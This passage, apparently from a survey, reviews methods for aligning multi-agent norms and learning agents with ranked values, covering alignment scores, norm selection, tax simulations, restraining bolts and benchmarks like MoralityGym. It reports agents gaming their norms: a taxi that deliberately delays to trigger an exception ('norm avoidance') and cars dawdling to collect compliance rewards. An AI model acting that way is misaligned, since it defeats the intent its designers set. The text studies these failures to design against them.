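where P is the set of paths possible under n, |p| is the number of transitions in path p, and the inner sum runs over those transitions. One averages the changes along each path and then averages over the paths. (One passage in the paper gives R the opposite sign, but its worked example counts a change for the worse as negative.)

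In that example, a car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. Under the norm "always drive slowly", it stays safe, so nothing changes and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", it can go from safe to unsafe, a change of −0.2, and then to an accident, a further change of −0.4. Barez and Torr average over four possible paths and get an alignment of about −0.22.

The score measures improvement, so a norm that left a wrecked car as it was would also get 0, and it makes sense to compare norms only from the same starting point. Barez and Torr define the relative alignment of two norms as the difference between their scores, which is 0.22 here in favour of driving slowly. For simplicity, they count every path as equally likely. A crash on one path in four therefore makes up a quarter of the score even if it happens once in a million trips, so a designer would want to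 add probabilities before relying on the number. Barez and Torr had not tested the formula on a real system.

With several values, they take the plain average of the preferences:

R(s, s′) = (R₁(s, s′) + R₂(s, s′) + … + Rₖ(s, s′)) / k

This is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the result depends on how the designer scales each value and how many values are listed. A designer who ranks timeliness above civility can enter that ranking only by first converting it into weights.

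A norm's alignment score is also an average across agents. Suppose a norm improves the situation by 0.2 for each of nine agents and worsens it by 1, the maximum, for the tenth agent. The average is (1.8 − 1)/10 = 0.08, which is positive, so the norm counts as aligned. Barez and Torr acknowledge that an egalitarian way of combining preferences could give a different result from a utilitarian one.

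### Picking norms from a list

Regulators often need to decide which proposals on a list to adopt, and the list can be long. By November 2017, for example, a website that lets French citizens take part in lawmaking had gathered 1,411 proposed articles in 11 consultations. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) cites this site as a use for its method, which picks the best subset of the candidate norms.

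The designer first records how the norms relate to one another. Two norms are exclusive if they cannot be in force together, and substitutable if either can replace the other. One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other does. For example, a rule for all passengers generalises a rule for visitors. A set of norms is sound if it contains no exclusive pairs and no redundant norms.

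Next, the designer scores how far each norm supports each value, from −1 for complete demotion to 1 for complete promotion. The value ranking supplies the weights. A value's weight is a small number ε plus the weights of the values immediately below it:

u(v) = ε + the sum of u(v′) over the values v′ immediately below v

If every ε is 1, three values in strict order get weights of 3, 2 and 1. A norm's utility is the sum of its support scores, each multiplied by the corresponding weight, and a set's utility is the sum over its norms. The software searches for the sound set with the highest utility. It gives each norm a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the norm is in the set and 0 if not, and adds a constraint xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for each exclusive pair. The full version also accounts for the norms' costs and how many of the proposals the chosen set represents.

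Here is an invented case with three values. An office ranks safety above timeliness and timeliness above civility, and it is considering three norms for its delivery robots:

| Norm | Safety (weight 3) | Timeliness (weight 2) | Civility (weight 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at every corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep moving when delivering to a meeting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Never hold up people walking behind | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

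The first norm excludes each of the other two, which are compatible with each other. The office must therefore choose between the first norm, with a utility of 3, and the other two together, with a utility of 2 + 1 = 3. These options tie even though the ranking puts safety first.

Serramia and colleagues avoid ties by drawing each ε at random between 0 and 1. The weights are then ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ for safety, ε₂ + ε₃ for timeliness and ε₃ for civility. Stopping at corners is chosen if ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ > ε₂ + 2ε₃, which simplifies to ε₁ > ε₃, so whether the robots stop at corners depends on the random draw. When the regulator calls values equal, the software also picks at random which of them to rank higher.

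The support scores can also change which norms are chosen. If the designer records that stopping at corners slightly harms timeliness, with a score of −0.25, the utility of that norm falls to 2.5. The other two norms are then chosen when every ε is 1, even though safety still ranks first.

Finding the best set of norms is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but the method handled large lists in tests. With 5,000 norms and randomly assigned values, a standard solver took a median of 227 seconds, compared with 199 seconds without the values. Describing the norms correctly is harder. In a border control example from Serramia and colleagues, one norm lets all passengers cross without any formality, and others require forms or passport registration. They report that the best set combines free crossing with a duty on local passengers to fill in a form. These two norms conflict,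 but the program prevents only the conflicts that the designer has listed, and nobody had marked these norms as exclusive. By the paper's own scores, the best set should have been free crossing alone, because the form demotes the more important value.

### Keeping faith with the ranking

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), by part of the same team, identifies a worse problem with the utilities. It extends the border example so that free crossing serves freedom of movement and six other norms serve safety. The regulator ranks freedom of movement higher. Under the 2018 method, with every ε set to 1, free crossing has a utility of 2 and each safety norm has a utility of 1. Three compatible safety norms therefore have a total utility of 3 and are chosen over free crossing, against the regulator's ranking, because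 more norms serve safety.

Their replacement doesn't ask the designer for scores, only for which values each norm promotes. It has three steps:

1. Give each value's rank to the group of norms that promote it.
2. Rank the individual norms. Compare two norms by how many top-ranked values each promotes, then by how many second-ranked values, and so on.
3. Rank the sets of norms. Compare two sets by how many top-ranked norms each contains, then by how many second-ranked norms, and so on.

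The second step uses lex-cel, one way to rank norms that serve several values. Lex-cel comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine preferences. In the earlier calendar example, it ranks the duty to warn colleagues above the ban on reading calendars, because only the duty serves timeliness, the top value.

Comparing every possible set would take too long, since 7 norms already have 128 subsets. Serramia and colleagues therefore convert the ranking into weights that a solver can use, and prove that the result is the same. Each norm's weight is 1 more than the combined weight of all the norms ranked below it. At the border, free crossing gets a weight of 7 and the six safety norms get 1 each, so free crossing outweighs all six combined. In the robot case the weights are again 4, 2 and 1, so stopping at corners takes priority. Because the method recalculates the weights for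 each list, it also works when several norms serve one value. If the office adds a second timeliness norm, the safety norm's weight rises to 6, which is still more than the other three norms' total of 5.

This method follows a strict ranking faithfully but handles ties oddly. If the regulator values free movement and safety equally, all seven border norms get the same rank, and the method selects the largest sound set. That set consists of three safety norms, the same result as when safety ranks first. When values tie, the method favours the side with more compatible proposals, so anyone who wants more safety rules can get them by splitting one proposal into three.

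The method ranks larger sets higher because one of its axioms holds that adding a norm always improves a set. That is reasonable if every candidate norm is beneficial and nothing else matters. But each added norm could conflict with the others in some situation, and the ranking does not account for this risk. Nor does it account for how strongly a norm supports a value, and the method cannot represent norms that demote one. *Value-aligned norm selection*, a doctoral thesis by Serramia Amoros (2021), extends the method with labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion, so the designer still doesn't have to choose numbers.

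### Where the support scores come from

Some designers will still want numerical support scores. The 2018 method takes these scores as given, while Serramia Amoros derives them from judgements about the actions that the norms regulate. Each value has two judgement functions, one for performing an action and one for skipping it, and both range from −1 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy). Performing and skipping the same action cannot both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy, so the product of the two judgements is never positive.

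A promotion function converts these judgements into a score for the norm. Obliging or permitting a praiseworthy action should promote the value (a positive score), and prohibiting it should demote the value (a negative score). The signs are reversed for blameworthy actions, and norms about neutral actions should score 0. A simple function that meets these conditions scores an obligation as half the difference between the judgement on performing the action and the judgement on skipping it. A prohibition gets the negative of that score.

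The thesis illustrates the judgement functions with an agent that finds garbage in its way and cares about civility and timeliness. For civility, carrying the garbage to a bin scores 1 and not doing so scores 0, since the garbage isn't the agent's. For timeliness, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5. Throwing the garbage aside scores −0.8 and 0.8 for civility, because it might hit someone, and 1 and −1 for timeliness. Throwing it aside after checking that nobody is nearby scores 0.8 and 0 for civility, and 0.5 and −0.5 for timeliness.

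Applying the simple function to these judgements, with a weight of 2 for the higher value and 1 for the lower, gives these results:

| Obligation | Civility | Timeliness | Total, civility first | Total, timeliness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the garbage to a bin | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Throw it aside | −0.8 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Throw it aside if nobody is nearby | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

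The conditional norm wins under both rankings. A designer who finds a norm like this doesn't need to settle which value matters more.

However, the conditional norm gives no guidance when somebody is nearby. The designer could instead require the bin and forbid throwing altogether, which covers every situation. With civility first, the ban scores 0.6 and the pair scores 1.1, which is still less than 1.3. The method scores each norm by its content, not by how often it applies. It also chooses only from the list, so the obvious improvement, a norm that requires the bin when somebody is nearby, can be chosen only if someone has listed it.

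### Searching for norms by simulation

Montes and Sierra argue that whether a norm supports a value should be tested by putting the norm into force and observing what happens. They therefore object to any scoring of norms by their content. Their norms have adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate, and software searches for the settings with the best results.

The designer first states what each value means in the system at hand, as a function f that scores every state from −1 to 1. The alignment of a set of norms N is the expected score of the final state:

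Algn(N, v) = E[f(final state under N)]

The program estimates this by running many simulations and averaging the results.

This definition is closer to Barez and Torr's than it looks. Suppose R(s, s′) is half of f(s′) − f(s). The changes along a path then add up to half the difference between the last score and the first, because the scores in between cancel. If all paths have the same starting state and length, and both methods give them the same probabilities, the two methods rank norms identically. Both ignore the states in between, so a policy that leaves everyone destitute for nine rounds and repairs the damage in the tenth can score perfectly. Montes and Sierra mention two alternatives, averaging f over all the states visited or taking its lowest value among them.

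Their test model is a society of 200 agents, each with a random initial wealth between 0 and 100. In each round the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 percent and goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. Four norms govern the system:

- the tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth,
- the share of the fund that each fifth receives,
- the probability of catching an evader, which can be at most one half,
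- the fine for those who are caught.

The designer wants equality and fairness. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Fairness is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. To pursue both, Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores, and make the product negative if both scores are negative. They search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best settings found so far, and they estimate each alignment from 500 simulations of ten rounds. They also search for the norms whose lower score is as high as possible. The results were:

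| Norms optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (baseline) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The norms for equality nearly eliminate differences in wealth, but most evaders end up as the richest agents. The norms for fairness unexpectedly rely on taxes and redistribution rather than especially heavy fines or frequent detection. They tax the top two fifths at around 70 percent, because undetected evaders rise into those groups, and send much of the money to the middle. The poorest fifth pays 1 percent and receives only 2 percent of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there.

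Everyone else in the poorest fifth does too. That group contains 40 agents and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members have paid their taxes. The fairness score leaves them out because it measures only where the evaders end up. Few people would call this policy fair, but the search correctly applied the formula it was given, so the formula is at fault. A designer who scored fairness by whether honest agents end up better off than evaders would probably get different tax rates.

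In this model, evaders always evade and the other agents always comply, so the experiment doesn't show how the norms would work on agents that weigh timeliness against civility, or avoidance against the risk of a fine. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on the mix of agents, and describe their choice of ten evaders as arbitrary.

### How much each norm contributes

A designer who has found a good set of norms may want to know which of them do the work. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, which economists devised to divide a team's earnings among its members. Start from a baseline in which nothing changes (no tax, no detection and no fines). Add the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each one changes the alignment when it arrives. A norm's Shapley value is its average change. For norm i in a set N, the formula is

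φᵢ = Σ [ |M|! (|N| − |M| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ Algn(M with i) − Algn(M) ]

where M runs over every subset of N that doesn't include i. With four norms there are eight such subsets.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column describes the norms optimised for that goal, and its figures should add up to the improvement over the baseline. They do for equality (0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61) and fairness (1.52). The published figures for the product add up to 0.83, but the improvement is 0.88.

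Tax rates account for most of the gain in equality. Fairness depends about as much on how the fund is shared out as on catching and fining evaders, which supports the explanation that the norms punish evaders by directing money elsewhere.

A norm that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can average zero, so the zero in the last column does not show that the tax rates do nothing for the product and can be removed. Montes and Sierra prove that a zero means a norm has no effect only if adding a norm never lowers the alignment. They checked this condition by brute force, and it holds for the equality norms but fails for the other two sets.

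### Compatible values and trade-offs

Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under some norms if every value has an alignment of at least d with them. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the norms for equality, but to 0.60 under the norms for fairness and 0.74 under the norms that maximise the lower of the two alignments. Whether two values conflict therefore depends partly on the norms in force, as it did on the price of the table in Chhogyal and colleagues' example. A designer who sees two values conflict under the current norms should look for other norms before deciding which value to sacrifice.

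Searching for the highest compatibility applies the maximin rule to norms, and it has the same weakness. The norms it finds score 0.03 higher on equality but 0.14 lower on fairness than the norms that maximize the product. Montes and Sierra concede that this isn't much of an improvement.

None of the four optimised sets beats another on both values, so the choice depends on the priority between equality and fairness. If equality ranks strictly first, the designer must choose the norms for equality and accept rich evaders. If the values are weighted instead, let w be the weight on equality. The norms for fairness are the best of the four if w is below about 0.31, the norms for the product are best from there to about 0.82, and the norms for equality are best above about 0.83. The maximin norms are best only between about 0.82 and 0.83, a range narrow enough to be an effect of rounding. As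 in the doorway example, the choice is stable over a wide range of weights.

Running one search per goal becomes awkward with many values. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, optimise all the values together using multi-objective evolutionary algorithms. Such algorithms typically keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on all counts, and leave the final choice to the designer. The model allows groups of agents to have their own values, alongside those of the system as a whole. Riad and colleagues tried several algorithms on two simplified tax scenarios, one with two values and one with five. They found that the choice of algorithm affects the solution, and stress that a designer should understand how the values are related before ranking them. Ranking one value above another changes little if the two rise and fall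 together.

### Will the agents adopt the norms?

A set of norms may fit the designer's values and still fail because the agents prefer to act otherwise. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) looks for stable norms, meaning that once every agent follows them, no agent gains by switching to others. In every run of a traffic simulation, the cars settled on norms that prevent collisions, as long as their preferences gave enough weight to avoiding them. When those preferences changed, the cars tended to adopt different norms.

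The method cannot produce norms that go against the agents' own goals. If avoiding collisions is not among the cars' goals, the method finds no stable norm that prevents them, and the proposed remedy is to add sanctions. The tax model omits this problem because its 190 honest agents pay whatever tax the norms set. An institution that selects norms to fit a value system should therefore also check what each agent would gain by breaking them.

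### Conflicts that remain after selection

Norms that score well together can still conflict in a particular case. If the designer marks T and C as exclusive, for example, the program must drop one of them for good, although they rarely conflict. Otherwise, the program can adopt both, and the agent in the doorway still faces the same conflict. The constraints also apply mostly to pairs of norms, so, like pairwise conflict detection, they can miss conflicts that arise only among three or more norms.

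Simulation is no safer, because an average gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose the doorway is blocked on one morning in ten. On the other nine, the agent complies with both norms and scores 1. On the tenth, with equal weights and the original scores, it gets 0.5 for pushing through or waiting and 0.65 for briefly excusing itself. Its average over the ten mornings is 0.95 if it pushes through or waits and 0.965 if it excuses itself. The difference is only 0.015, which a search could easily miss among random variation between runs.

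A designer can deal with foreseeable conflicts separately. For each group of norms, the designer lists the situations in which all their conditions hold and checks whether some available action complies with all of them. Where none does, the designer applies the value system to that situation in advance and writes the answer into the norms. With equal weights the answer in the doorway is the brief excuse, so the designer could amend both norms:

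- **Norm T:** be there at the start, or within a minute of it if a conversation blocks the only way in.
- **Norm C:** do not interrupt a conversation, except with a brief excuse if it blocks the only way to a meeting that is about to start.

Excusing oneself now complies with both norms, while pushing through and waiting each break one. The people in the doorway can also read the rule beforehand and know what to expect.

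Someone will have to rewrite these exceptions if the users' values change. The exceptions also cover only situations the designer thought of, so in a case like the ambulance at the bollards, the agent still has to decide using the values themselves.

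## How do learning agents apply value priorities over a course of action?

A learning agent can find out by trial and error which courses of action lead to conflicts between norms, whereas a designer who writes exceptions into norms has to foresee the situations in which they conflict. A priority among the norms guides what the agent learns. Most methods for training such agents rank or weight norms, so the designer expresses value priorities by giving a higher rank or a larger weight to the norms that serve the more important value.

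### Uncertain effects and norms that extend over time

In the doorway example, each action had one known result. Suppose the assistant must now choose between two corridors before it can see whether anyone is in them. The short corridor gets the assistant to the meeting on time, but with probability p people are talking there, and the noise of its wheels interrupts them. The long corridor is always empty but makes the assistant late.

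An agent that ranks civility first compares the expected number of interruptions, which is p for the short corridor and 0 for the long one. It must take the long corridor whenever p is above zero, so it would be late every morning even if the short corridor led to an interruption only once in ten thousand times. If the agent instead weighs a late arrival and an interruption equally, it takes the short corridor unless an interruption is certain. Strict rankings are impractical under uncertainty because nearly every action has some chance of breaking the top norm.

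Norm T requires the agent to be in the room when the meeting starts, but it doesn't require any particular step beforehand. An action that breaks no norm now, such as setting off with a nearly flat battery, can make a later violation unavoidable. The agent therefore has to compare whole courses of action.

The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and usually a reward for each step. A policy specifies what to do in every state. Its value, starting from state s, is

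V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, observes the rewards and gradually estimates how valuable each action is in each state.

Temporal logic adds "always", "eventually" and "until", which is enough to express many norms. For example, the agent breaks T if it has the document and stays out of the room until the meeting starts. Software can turn such a formula into an automaton, which reads events one at a time and detects when the formula becomes true. The agent uses the automaton to keep track of what it has already done about each norm.

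An agent may also be unsure which norms apply. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) studies this problem for a single decision. The agent chooses the option that breaks norms with the smallest total weight, and the best option can depend on whether one calculates from the agent's beliefs or from the facts. For example, the assistant may wait because it believes that two people are talking, when they are holding the door for it and going in would be best. Engesser and Ciabattoni give conditions under which the two calculations agree and standard optimisation software can find the best option.

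### Paying to suspend a norm

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz combined temporal norms, expressed as logical formulas, with Markov decision processes. Earlier planners looked for the policy most likely to satisfy every formula. When the norms conflict, that probability is zero for all policies, so it gives no basis for choosing a good policy over a bad one.

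Their solution lets the agent decide at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm pauses its automaton for that step and costs the norm's weight. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected value of

Σ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

It therefore suspends the less important norms, and for as short a time as it can.

The test case was a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. It has up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not talk to people while they are speaking (5), do not be damaged (200), and do not injure people or allow them to come to harm (40,000). The discount factor is 0.99. The robot faced four situations:

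- **Ordinary cleaning.** The person keeps making messes and the battery runs down, so the robot can't keep the rooms clean all the time. It takes breaks to recharge, because a flat battery would mean suspending the cleaning norm forever.
- **A puddle.** Vacuuming it would damage the robot, at a cost of 200. The puddle evaporates in three steps, so waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. The robot waits, and cleans the other room if there is a mess in it.
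- **Broken glass.** At each step there is a 12.5 percent chance that the person walks in and gets hurt. Leaving the glass for one step costs 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage.
- **Broken glass and a phone call.** The robot can now warn the person, who is probably on the phone. The interruption has an expected cost of about 4, and leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 100. The total of 104 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts and doesn't vacuum.

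These are sensible choices, but the last one depends on the discount factor, γ. The total penalty for suspending a norm forever is the norm's weight divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times the weight when γ is 0.99. If γ were 0.996, it would be 250 times the weight. The warning plan's penalty would then be about 254, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. It is hard to see why this setting should decide whether a dirty floor matters more than a damaged robot. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should be discounted at all.

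The weights also only approximate a strict ranking. Suspending the three lesser norms forever would carry a penalty of 20,600, less than the penalty for one certain injury. But a single 0.4 percent risk of injury carries a penalty of only 160, so the robot would accept that risk to a person to avoid damage to itself. Raising the injury weight would reduce the acceptable risk, but never to zero.

The method is limited in practice because its computation grows exponentially with the number of norms and the agent must know all the transition probabilities in advance.

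### Restraining bolts

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan train an agent that learns from experience through multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal formulas with rewards attached. The original version rewarded the agent whenever it satisfied a formula.

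Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car satisfies this rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so it can collect rewards by dawdling on an empty road. In some environments, every choice of rewards leads the agent either to dawdle or to ignore the norm. The normative version of the bolt therefore punishes violations and does not reward compliance.

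The remaining problem is how large the punishments should be. Designers previously set them by trial and error. With an ordered bolt, the designer supplies only a strict ranking of the norms, and software works out the punishments:

1. Write a formula for the violation of each norm and turn it into an automaton.
2. Treat avoiding violations of each norm as a separate objective, alongside the reward for the agent's task.
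3. Compute every policy that would be best under some set of weights.
4. From these, pick the policy that the ranking favours. It has the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then the fewest of the second, and so on.
5. Find the smallest weights that make this policy the best one, and use them as punishments during training.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying the ranking always exists, and that any policy optimal under the computed weights satisfies it. As noted earlier, some set of weights always reproduces a ranking over a finite list of options with known scores, and this result extends that point to whole policies.

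The method's test case is a merchant who gathers wood and ore on a small map and sells them at a market. Its higher-priority norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its lower-priority norm is to stay out of dangerous areas, but the only way to the market crosses one. With only the lower-priority norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable dangerous area, reached the market and avoided a second dangerous area, although going through that one would have earned it more resources.

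The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger, so the norm with the higher priority got the smaller weight. This can happen because the weights depend on the whole environment, including how often the agent can break each norm and what the task already rewards. Selling goods at the market already earns a reward, which probably explains why a small punishment was enough. A designer who assigned weights by importance alone could easily have got the wrong behaviour, and an inspector can't infer the agent's priorities from its weights.

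A second experiment tested contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken. If bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, it must hand over its goods instead of fighting or running away. Each norm has its own punishment, 2.9 for entering the area and 67.7 for failing to hand over the goods. A merchant that has already broken the first norm can't undo that punishment, but it still has a reason to avoid the second. When the experimenters forced it through the first dangerous area, it handed over its goods and then avoided the next area. An assistant that had to apologise after interrupting would learn in the same way.

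Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, designers can also switch norms on and off. In a third experiment, the merchant was forbidden to cut wood, but after 15 steps it gained permission if it had no wood. It passed the first tree, cut the second and left the rest alone. Changing the norms may require new weights, but the software doesn't have to repeat the slowest part of the computation.

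Computing the weights is very slow. For the market conflict, with a toy map and two norms, it took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The method also relies on a simple form of learning that stores a value for every state and action, which Neufeld and colleagues call unsuitable for complex environments.

The guarantee also applies only to the discounted number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 100 steps from now counts as 0.37 of a violation now. Two such violations count as 0.73, so an agent can satisfy the ranking by breaking its top norm twice later to avoid breaking it once now. When a task has a definite end, designers can avoid this by not discounting violations.

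### Minimising violations first

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a thesis, casts the learning agent as Pinocchio and its normative adviser as Jiminy Cricket. The agent estimates the expected reward and expected violations of each action separately. It chooses the action with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to break ties. Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate because an unbounded reward could always become large enough to outweigh a violation. Neufeld and colleagues address this problem by computing weights for the particular environment, which Alcaraz's agent doesn't need.

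Whether something counts as a violation depends on arguments from models of the stakeholders. In the main example, an autonomous taxi is not allowed to stop on the road. The taxi company's model includes the argument that taxis are exempt, but the law-enforcement model includes the counterargument that there is a parking space nearby, so the norm stands. By default, all norms count equally and the agent minimises the number of violations. Alcaraz suggests two ways of adding priorities. The agent can learn a separate estimate for each norm and consider them in ranked order, or it can weight the norms, so that many small violations can be worse than one serious violation.

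Alcaraz also proposes a remedy for excessive strictness, a tolerance margin. Suppose three actions have the following estimates:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent chooses a. An agent with a margin of 0.3 treats a and c as equally compliant and chooses c for its higher reward. In the corridor example, a margin of 0.05 would let an agent that ranks civility first take the short corridor as long as the chance of interrupting someone was at most 5 percent. The agent applies the margin separately to each decision, though, so small risks can add up over a long errand.

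In simulations on a small grid, the strict taxi learned to avoid violations. It earned 77 of a possible 79 points in one version of the task and the maximum of 140.5 in another. On a map with a shortcut across the pavement, the strict taxi avoided the shortcut, while a taxi with a margin of one violation took it and earned more.

The taxi that earned the maximum put off collecting its passenger until the evening, when it would count as late and the speed limit would no longer apply. Its designer hadn't intended this. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance when an agent deliberately brings about an exception so that it doesn't have to comply. This is a serious problem for anyone who resolves value conflicts by writing exceptions into norms. If norm C allows a brief excuse when a meeting is about to start, an assistant that gains from interrupting could learn to wait until then.

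Alcaraz's remedy adds estimates that steer the agent away from states it reaches by deliberately defeating a norm. The policy with the highest reward behaved correctly in one of six small test cases, while three versions of the remedy did so in four, five and six.

On value alignment, Alcaraz draws a line between values and norms. An earlier framework called AJAR, on which the pipeline builds, gives each moral value its own judge. One way for the judge to score the agent is by the share of accepted arguments that speak in its favour:

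score = pros / (pros + cons)

AJAR then combines these scores with the reward for the task, so a large enough reward can compensate for a poor score on a value. Alcaraz accepts such compromises in ethics but not for norms, because complying with norms is an obligation. The thesis reviews other systems that learn priorities among values, including one by Chaput that asks users what to do when it meets an unfamiliar kind of dilemma. The pipeline itself doesn't learn an ordering of values, and the only priority built into its agent places norms above the task.

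### Learning reasons and their order from feedback

In the architecture that Dargasz proposed in 2025, the agent learns its priorities from experience. The delivery robot on the narrow bridge learns both its default rules and their order of priority from the moral judge.

At first the robot may have no rule making a person in the water a reason to act, so it continues its delivery. The judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue, and the robot adds a rule to that effect. The judge's later verdicts determine whether this rule or the ban on pushing people off the bridge takes priority.

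The robot then needs a different technique for each obligation. To obey the ban on pushing people, it can use a shield, a filter that blocks any action that would break the ban. It learns to perform rescues through ordinary reinforcement learning instead, because a rescue takes a series of actions and no single step amounts to a failure that a shield could block.

This design lets the robot reuse what it has learned wherever the same facts hold. If it learns on one bridge that rescue takes priority, it can apply that rule on a bridge with a different layout. The robot can also cite the rule it acted on, which an agent trained only on rewards can't do.

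A fixed order between two rules also does not depend on how likely a rescue is to succeed, so the robot might push someone into dangerous water for a slim chance of saving someone else. Dargasz raises this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for the framework. The first experiments showed that the robot could learn to reason and act as intended, but the moral judge was a program with fixed rules, whereas real stakeholders may contradict each other or themselves.

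### Do standard learning methods respect a ranking?

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, built a benchmark to find out. Its central idea is the morality chain, a list of norms in strict order of force, meaning how strongly each one prescribes or prohibits something. For each norm, software scores the agent's policy from 0 to 1, where 1 is full compliance. The overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight follows from the ones below it:

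wᵢ₋₁ = (wᵢ + … + wₖ + 1) / β

β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should matter. With two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1, so a difference of 0.01 in the top norm's score outweighs the entire range of the lower norm's score.

In one scenario, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three people on another track, or push a bystander in front of it, killing one. The chain contains a norm against causing harm by direct personal action and a norm against deaths in general. Applying the formula to each action gives these scores:

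| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The best action changes with the ranking, as it should. But under the first ranking, letting two more people die lowers the score by only 0.002. A score close to 1 therefore shows that the agent respected its top norm, but gives almost no information about how well it followed the others.

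The benchmark contains 98 such scenarios on small grids, where the agent also earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly and unharmed. Rosen and colleagues used four chains. One minimises harm to humans, then animals, then robots. Another puts avoiding direct personal harm first, and the other two add a norm about the agent's own safety. They compared random behaviour with four learners based on standard algorithms:

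- PPO learns from the task reward alone.
- Shaped PPO learns from the task reward minus a moral cost, which uses the weights of the chain.
- CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two methods from research on safe reinforcement learning, maximise the task reward while trying to keep the moral cost below a limit.

These are four of the 14 combinations of chain and scenario that they report:

| Top priority | Scenario | Shaped PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO | Random |
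|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest humans harmed | One switch | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Fewest humans harmed | Switch7, a more complex switching task | 0.786 | 0.470 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| No personal harm | Push or switch | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| No personal harm, with a norm on self-preservation | Push, switch or self-sacrifice | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.625 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

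Shaped PPO came first in all 14. PPO did worse than random behaviour in 12 and PPO-Lagrangian in 13, so limiting moral cost during training does not guarantee that the agent will respect the ranking. A random agent sometimes bumps into the lever, while an agent that heads straight for its goal may never touch it. The metric can mislead, since random behaviour scores 0.955 in the last row.

Shaped PPO and CPO did well on the highest norms and often badly on the lower ones. For example, they protected humans and animals but sacrificed themselves, even when the chain gave some weight to the agent's own safety. PPO did the reverse, as expected given that its reward penalizes getting hurt.

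Shaped PPO's success is encouraging but limited, because its training signal used the same weights as the test and an expert chose how heavily to count the moral cost against the task. The result shows that a standard learner can follow a ranking when someone translates it into suitable costs. Morality chains also can't represent ties, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge, so the benchmark doesn't test what an agent does when two norms have equal force.

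### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent tends to favour some values over others even before anyone gives it a ranking. *Agent-ValueBench* measures these tendencies with 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Each task sets two values against each other without stating the conflict, so the agent has to notice it while using its tools. Psychologists checked two model solutions for each task, one favouring each value. A second language model scores how closely the agent's actions fit each value, and a statistical model uses many such comparisons to estimate how the agent ranks the values.

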